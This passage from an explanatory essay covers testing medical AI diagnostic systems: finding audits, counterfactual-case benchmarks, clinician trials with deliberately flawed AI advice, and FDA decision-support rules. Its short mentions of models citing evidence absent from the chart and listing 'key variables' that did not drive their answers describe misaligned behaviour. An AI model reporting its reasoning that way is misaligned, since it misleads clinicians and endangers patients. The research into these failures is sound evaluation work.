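| Swollen calf only | 0 |
| Operation only | 0.5 |
| Both | 3 |

The calf alone raises the margin by 1 and the operation alone raises it by 1.5. If the two effects simply added up, the margin with both would be −1 + 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. It is actually 3, so the joint effect is

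3 − 0 − 0.5 + (−1) = 1.5

The same calculation can reveal overlapping findings. Suppose the margin is −1 with neither swelling nor tenderness in the calf, 0.6 with swelling alone, 0.5 with tenderness alone and 0.8 with both. If a tester hides only one finding, the margin stays positive and the model's answer is still embolism, so someone who tested the findings only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But hiding both changes the answer to a rival diagnosis. The joint effect is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 + (−1) = −1.3, and the negative sign shows that the two findings partly duplicate each other.

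A large or negative joint effect can be correct. For example, evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma. Liao and colleagues therefore use the roles described earlier to flag only suspicious effects, such as an absent symptom that raises support for a disease. Clinical reviewers then decide whether each flagged effect is a fault.

### What the audit found

Liao and colleagues tested five small open models on three datasets. On DDXPlus, supporting evidence and reasonable competition between diagnoses accounted for 87–90% of the total strength of the effects. The table shows the share they flagged as misuse of absent or negated findings.

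| Model | Accuracy on DDXPlus | Flagged share of effect strength |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 74.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 73.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 2.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.0% | 2.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 54.6% | 3.0% |

The researchers stress that the models rank differently on accuracy than on how much they rely on supporting evidence. On this fault, though, the more accurate models mostly did better. Five models are too few to establish either pattern.

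Five medical reviewers then judged 130 strong effects from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them or how the program had labelled them. They considered 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects came from the 20 that the program had flagged for misuse of an absent or negated finding. In some, "no recent travel" raised support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, details about a rash, such as whether it peeled, raised support for a groin hernia.

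Of the 130 sampled effects, 11 (8.5%) were invalid, but this rate doesn't generalize to all effects in these models because the researchers deliberately picked strong effects and took a set number from each category. For example, flagged misuse of absent findings made up 15% of the sample but only 2.5% of the strong effects on DDXPlus. The sample also can't show how many diagnoses rest on invalid effects, because one diagnosis can involve dozens of effects.

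An invalid effect may not change the diagnosis. When the researchers removed the skin details from a hernia case, the margin for hernia rose by 2.25, so the model hadn't depended on them. But removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, lowered BioMistral's margin for that disease by 6.13 and changed its diagnosis. Family history is a legitimate clue here, but the model seems to have relied too heavily on seeing the disease's name.

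### Changing a finding instead of hiding it

Removing the woman's swollen calf from the case description leaves the condition of that calf unknown, whereas writing "both calves are normal" gives the model evidence against a clot. Researchers test how a model responds to contrary evidence by writing counterfactual cases, which change a few details so that a different diagnosis becomes correct.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the decisive findings in 5,383 cases so that the original diagnosis no longer applied. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. In 51.9% of those cases, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered version. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with the highest rates of this error.

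The results were better in *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), for which clinicians wrote 217 pairs of original and altered cases about mothers and children. GPT-5.4 failed 25.6% of the altered cases whose originals it had solved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 25.8%.

Both papers report a "bias trap rate", but MamaBench counts any wrong answer to the altered case, while MedEinst counts only a repeat of the original diagnosis. GPT-5's rate in MedEinst would be about 71% by the MamaBench definition, because it solved both cases in 15.8% of all pairs. MedEinst's cases are also unusually hard, because the researchers selected original cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely.

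A model can also fail an altered case through an ordinary mistake. In one MamaBench set-up, GPT-4o solved only the original case in 60 pairs and only the altered case in 32. Holding on to the original diagnosis can't explain the 32 failures on original cases, since GPT-4o never got that diagnosis right. Some of the 60 failures on altered cases are probably ordinary mistakes too.

The altered case must also be believable. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the MedEinst pairs and accepted 96.1%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which the model makes the smallest realistic change that should lead to a different answer. The researchers reject changes that are too dramatic or circular. For the woman with the hip replacement, adding "a scan has confirmed pneumonia" would change the right answer but would not show how the model weighs her symptoms.

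### Where the tests can mislead

The way a tester hides a finding can create the effect the test is supposed to measure. Liao and colleagues repeated part of their audit, replacing each hidden finding with "not specified". Suspicious effects per case fell only slightly for Qwen, from 2.38 to 2.17, but fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral. Most of BioMistral's apparent faults therefore depended on the text being missing.

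Some combinations of findings produce unrealistic charts. A chart that records a recent operation and a clear radiograph but no presenting complaint is unlike anything a doctor would send, so the model's response to it may not predict its behaviour on a ward. Changing the order of the findings can also alter the answer, so testers need to keep the order fixed.

Measuring joint effects doesn't completely solve the problem of overlapping evidence. Liao and colleagues analysed groups of up to three findings. If any one of four findings is enough for a diagnosis of embolism, hiding three of them leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

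The audit also relies on lettered answer options. A model may be biased toward certain letters or positions, and a list of diagnoses may prompt it to choose a disease it wouldn't have produced without the list. The results may therefore not apply when a doctor asks an open question and receives a written answer. The models in the audit wrote no explanations, so the audit shows which findings affected their choices but not whether their explanations would have faithfully reported those findings. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo found no test of faithfulness for free-text answers about long patient records.

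### When the test is worth its cost

For a single patient, checking the evidence may be enough, because a doctor can often use sound reasons even if those reasons didn't produce the system's answer. If the woman's calf, operation and radiograph justify a scan, they justify it regardless of how the system arrived at "embolism".

Whether the evidence influenced the answer matters more when a hospital wants to predict how the system will treat future patients. The system that reacts to "hip replacement" might score well for both accuracy and evidence in an orthopaedic ward, where many breathless patients have clots. Hiding those words would expose the weakness before the hospital used the system in its general emergency department.

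The full audit takes 256 prompts for a case with eight findings, or 128,000 for the 500 DDXPlus cases, while measuring accuracy on those cases takes 500. Limiting the audit to groups of up to three findings reduces this to 93 prompts per case. The prompts take little compute on a small model that returns one letter, but experts still have to judge whether the effects make medical sense. Written answers would take far more compute, especially with repeated runs.

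Testing whether the evidence influenced the answer is too slow and expensive to do for every patient. It is easiest to justify before a hospital adopts a system for serious decisions or starts using it on a different kind of patient. Unusually high accuracy on cases with little evidence is another good reason to test.

A hospital that suspects one cue is influencing the answers can run a much smaller test. It could take 50 cases that mention "hip replacement", remove the phrase from each, and give both versions to the system several times. The repeated answers to the unchanged cases would show how much the system varies by chance. A doctor could then check whether any change beyond that variation was medically reasonable.

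## What clinicians do with the diagnosis and its evidence

If good evidence protects patients, clinicians who see it should accept more of a system's right diagnoses and reject more of its wrong ones. Researchers test this by giving clinicians written cases along with advice that is sometimes wrong, often by design.

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after giving them suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

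### Heatmaps and biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation reduces this kind of damage. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read about patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

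The clinicians first judged two cases without a model and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest radiograph the model had used. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

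| Predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat but probably didn't recover the full loss.

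One bias that Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* led the model to give a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to realise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia and that the model was probably reacting to the patient's age. DeGrave and colleagues used similar maps to expose shortcuts in the COVID-19 programs. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, they were looking for shortcuts and could edit the images to check for them.

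Heatmaps don't seem to add much to good AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

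A heatmap shows which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model inferred from that area. Written reasons should be easier to check, because a doctor can compare each stated finding with the chart.

### Planted errors in written advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested written advice in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had error-free recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

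| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, accuracy on the leading diagnosis was about 29 points lower in the cases with errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

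*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The flawed advice gave a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electromyogram, a recording of the electrical activity in her muscles, that the physicians had never been given. A grader checking for grounding would have failed this answer, and a physician could have made the same check by rereading the case.

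The trial doesn't show whether the wrong diagnoses or the false evidence did more harm, because no group received one without the other. It also had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. And since everyone took the course, as Bihorac points out, nobody can tell how much the training helped.

### Right and wrong advice, with good and bad explanations

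Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closer to separating the two. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the Image Challenge, the quiz that Jin and colleagues had used. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

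- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Compared with the group that worked alone, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning, 5.0 points higher with the bare diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list. Only the first difference was statistically significant. The step-by-step group was also significantly more accurate than the other two groups that received advice.

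Spitzer and colleagues did not correct GPT-4's mistakes, so some advice paired a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation, or a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the group that saw five diagnoses, a match means agreement with the first one listed.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
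|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Whether the diagnosis was correct mattered far more than whether the explanation was. When the AI explained its reasoning step by step, radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis slightly more often if the explanation was wrong. Apparently they could often recognise the correct disease from the images and didn't reject the diagnosis because of a faulty explanation.

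The list of five protected radiologists least from wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so a doctor is less likely to think of a disease that isn't on it. That would be a drawback of a format that matches ordinary medical practice.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because the researchers randomised the format but not which cases GPT-4 got wrong. Its first diagnosis was wrong in only five, seven and four of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and those cases may have been harder for people too. A radiologist who would have reached the same diagnosis alone also counts as having followed the advice.

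Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the first item in its list. The step-by-step group still led after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for these differences. But on the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the list group 95.8%, and format no longer had a significant effect. This restriction also removed many of the cases in which an explanation could have mattered.

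A cleaner experiment would keep the advice the same and change only the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to do this. The researchers gave clinicians an AI's recommended insulin dose with a false explanation, made by shuffling how much each factor had supposedly contributed, and didn't tell them the explanation was false. This part of the study covered only ten cases and concerned doses, but the same method would work for diagnoses.

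A model's reasoning can also come too late to help clinicians. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians tried a second time to make a diagnosis after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The physicians rated the biased answers lower, so they seem to have noticed a problem but been unable to use that to improve their diagnoses. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer may only mean that the model didn't help.

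### Rejecting wrong advice is only half the job

A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. If a system is right in a share *p* of cases, and doctors agree with right advice at rate *r* and with wrong advice at rate *w*, then

doctors' accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) × *c*

where *c* is how often a doctor who rejects wrong advice reaches the right diagnosis instead.

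In Spitzer's step-by-step group, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases (*p*), and the radiologists accepted about 92% of its correct advice (*r*) and about 30% of its wrong advice (*w*). They got about 0.80 × 0.92 = 74% of cases right by agreeing with GPT-4, and rejected wrong advice in another 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. To beat GPT-4's 80%, they needed to find the right diagnosis in nearly half of those rejected cases. They evidently didn't, because Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

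The reasons may have helped the radiologists notice that something was wrong without leading them to a better answer. For the woman with the hip replacement, a doctor who discovers that the "shadow" on her radiograph doesn't exist can reject pneumonia but still has to think of an embolism. An answer that also gives the evidence against its diagnosis would help the doctor more.

### Does a system improve the doctor's own reasons?

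In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored the evidence that physicians wrote down themselves. They randomly assigned 25 physicians to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and another 25 to use only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, which had never been public.

For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. They could earn up to 12 points for the findings (2 for supporting and 2 for opposing findings per diagnosis), but at most 2 for the final diagnosis. Graders didn't take points off for sensible reasoning about a wrong diagnosis, so a physician who argued well for the wrong diagnosis could still score fairly well.

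Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), and the odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4. Both differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had carefully developed. The physicians wrote their own prompts, so many of them may never have seen an answer that good, rather than read one and ignored it. They were also short of time, at about nine minutes per case. A person in a hurry may know a finding and not write it down, whereas GPT-4 can fill in every box.

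*From Tool to Teammate* describes a follow-up trial in which physicians used a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate on a diagnosis. According to Bihorac, the 70 physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given the physician's list first and 3% of the time when it went first.

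A doctor who tells a system what she suspects may therefore get her own view back with new reasons. The reasons could all be true and well grounded, but the system's agreement would do little to confirm her diagnosis. She could avoid this by asking for the system's diagnosis without revealing her own, though that wouldn't necessarily make her more accurate. Bihorac also describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

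### The case for accuracy alone

Some critics think that clinicians don't need a system's reasons. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because it worked, without a good account of how. By the same standard, a hospital should choose a diagnostic system by its tested performance, and rejecting an accurate system because it gives no reasons would deprive patients of correct diagnoses.

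Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 that explanations can give false reassurance. A doctor who reads a plausible explanation may trust a wrong diagnosis more than if she had seen the diagnosis alone.

The trials give this position some support. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), one group of participants saw how well an AI had performed in tests, and two other groups saw different kinds of explanation. The test results were about as useful as the explanations. All three groups identified 60–62% of the patients with strep throat, compared with 10% when participants used a conventional clinical rule.

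The formula for doctors' accuracy also supports this position as systems improve. Suppose a newer system is right 95% of the time, but radiologists treat its advice as Spitzer's step-by-step group treated GPT-4's. Even if they found the right diagnosis every time they rejected a wrong one, they would score only 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 91%, compared with 95% if they accepted everything. In practice, doctors would probably learn to trust such a system more, but any checking that led them to reject right advice would introduce some errors.

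Reading a system's answers is also an uncertain way to judge how capable it is. Xu and colleagues asked 37 evaluators with different levels of medical expertise to rate analyses of nine cases. Models that scored higher on standard tests got higher ratings, but the gains shrank as scores rose. This may mean that doctors hardly notice the difference between two strong systems, or that the extra test points matter little in practice.

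### Two replies

One reply is that a tool may perform worse on new patients than it did in testing, as the COVID-19 programs did when DeGrave and colleagues tried them on images from other hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, therefore recommends asking whether a tool's developers studied "patients like mine".

But this is mainly an argument for more testing. A hospital can measure accuracy on its own patients, but London's comparison with drugs arguably supports measuring more than accuracy, since drug trials measure whether patients get better and most tests of diagnostic systems don't. Reasons are useful mostly to the people doing the testing, who can remove "hip replacement" from 50 cases and see what changes. Jabbour's trial suggests that doctors at the bedside will often miss the same kind of fault even when a heatmap shows it.

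A doctor can't tell from a system's 90% accuracy whether its diagnosis is correct for the patient in front of her. When she prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism, she can usually watch how the patient responds and stop the drug if it doesn't work. With a diagnosis, she may have to choose between a scan and antibiotics straight away, and the reasons for the diagnosis are often the only thing she can check.

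Whether checking the evidence helps a doctor depends on the system. With the hypothetical System A, good evidence usually accompanied a right diagnosis, so it gives her information that the accuracy figure can't. With System B, a right diagnosis is less likely when the evidence is better, so she would do better to ignore the evidence.

A system can also give the doctor a probability for each diagnosis. If testing has shown that its "60%" diagnoses are right about 60% of the time, she can use that number to judge how far to trust the diagnosis for a particular patient, even without any reasons. But she can't tell from the probability whether the system misread the chart or lacked the latest blood test.

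The trials support using tested performance to decide whether to adopt a system. They also show that a hospital can't assume its doctors will catch errors just because the system gives reasons. Reasons may still be useful after adoption, since Spitzer's step-by-step group did better than the group given diagnoses alone, at least before the comparison was limited to matched cases.

### The US rule on independent review

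US law makes that assumption in part. The exemption from device regulation mentioned earlier comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA explains it in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued earlier that month. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
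3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of replacing or directing it.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software is still a device if it fails any condition or gives recommendations to patients. Its developer can still sell it, but the FDA's device rules apply, which can include review before it goes on the market.

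The condition on images excludes several of the systems in these trials, however well they explain their output. A program is a device if it analyzes the woman's radiograph, but it can still qualify if it instead uses the radiologist's written report that the radiograph is clear.

The FDA normally treats a single specific diagnosis as a directive, so software that gives one would fail the third condition. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

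To help clinicians review a recommendation independently, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language what information the software needs, how the developers built and tested it, and which patients they tested it on. The output should show how the patient's details led to the recommendation and flag any that are missing. The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first.

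Two of the FDA's examples show how it applies its standard. One program lists treatments for patients with kidney failure. It passes because it identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports missing data. Another suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because the doctor can't see exactly which information it considered, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

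Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has moved its discussion of urgency from the third condition to the fourth, but still hasn't clarified when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer whose software suggests diagnoses for breathless patients therefore can't be sure whether it meets the condition.

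### What an evidence score can show about the rule

Scores for grounding, completeness and citations measure part of what a doctor needs to review an AI system's advice independently. A system that often invents test results gives her false evidence to review, and its developer would have trouble arguing that she can judge the advice for herself.

Accuracy can't replace any of this. A system that gave no reasons would fail the condition even if it was right 99% of the time, and a system could pass despite often being wrong if it laid out its basis clearly.

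However, a high evidence score wouldn't establish that a system meets the condition. Graders mark the answers, but much of what the FDA recommends, such as the description of the test patients, may appear only in the labelling. The score also doesn't indicate how long a doctor would need to check an answer, or whether she would have enough time.

The FDA faults the mammogram program for not disclosing the variables that influenced its recommendation, which is a question of faithfulness. A language model can always produce a list of "key variables", but Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept usually left the answer unchanged. A developer would have to change the findings and rerun the model to learn whether the listed variables had influenced its answer.

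The score also can't show that doctors will do the review. The legal condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and the biased model misled Jabbour's clinicians even though they had an explanation in front of them. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, and those developers could use Qazi's method. They would plant errors such as the missing electromyogram, give clinicians as much time as they have at work, and count how many reject the diagnosis. The test would also need correct diagnoses with sound evidence, or clinicians who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
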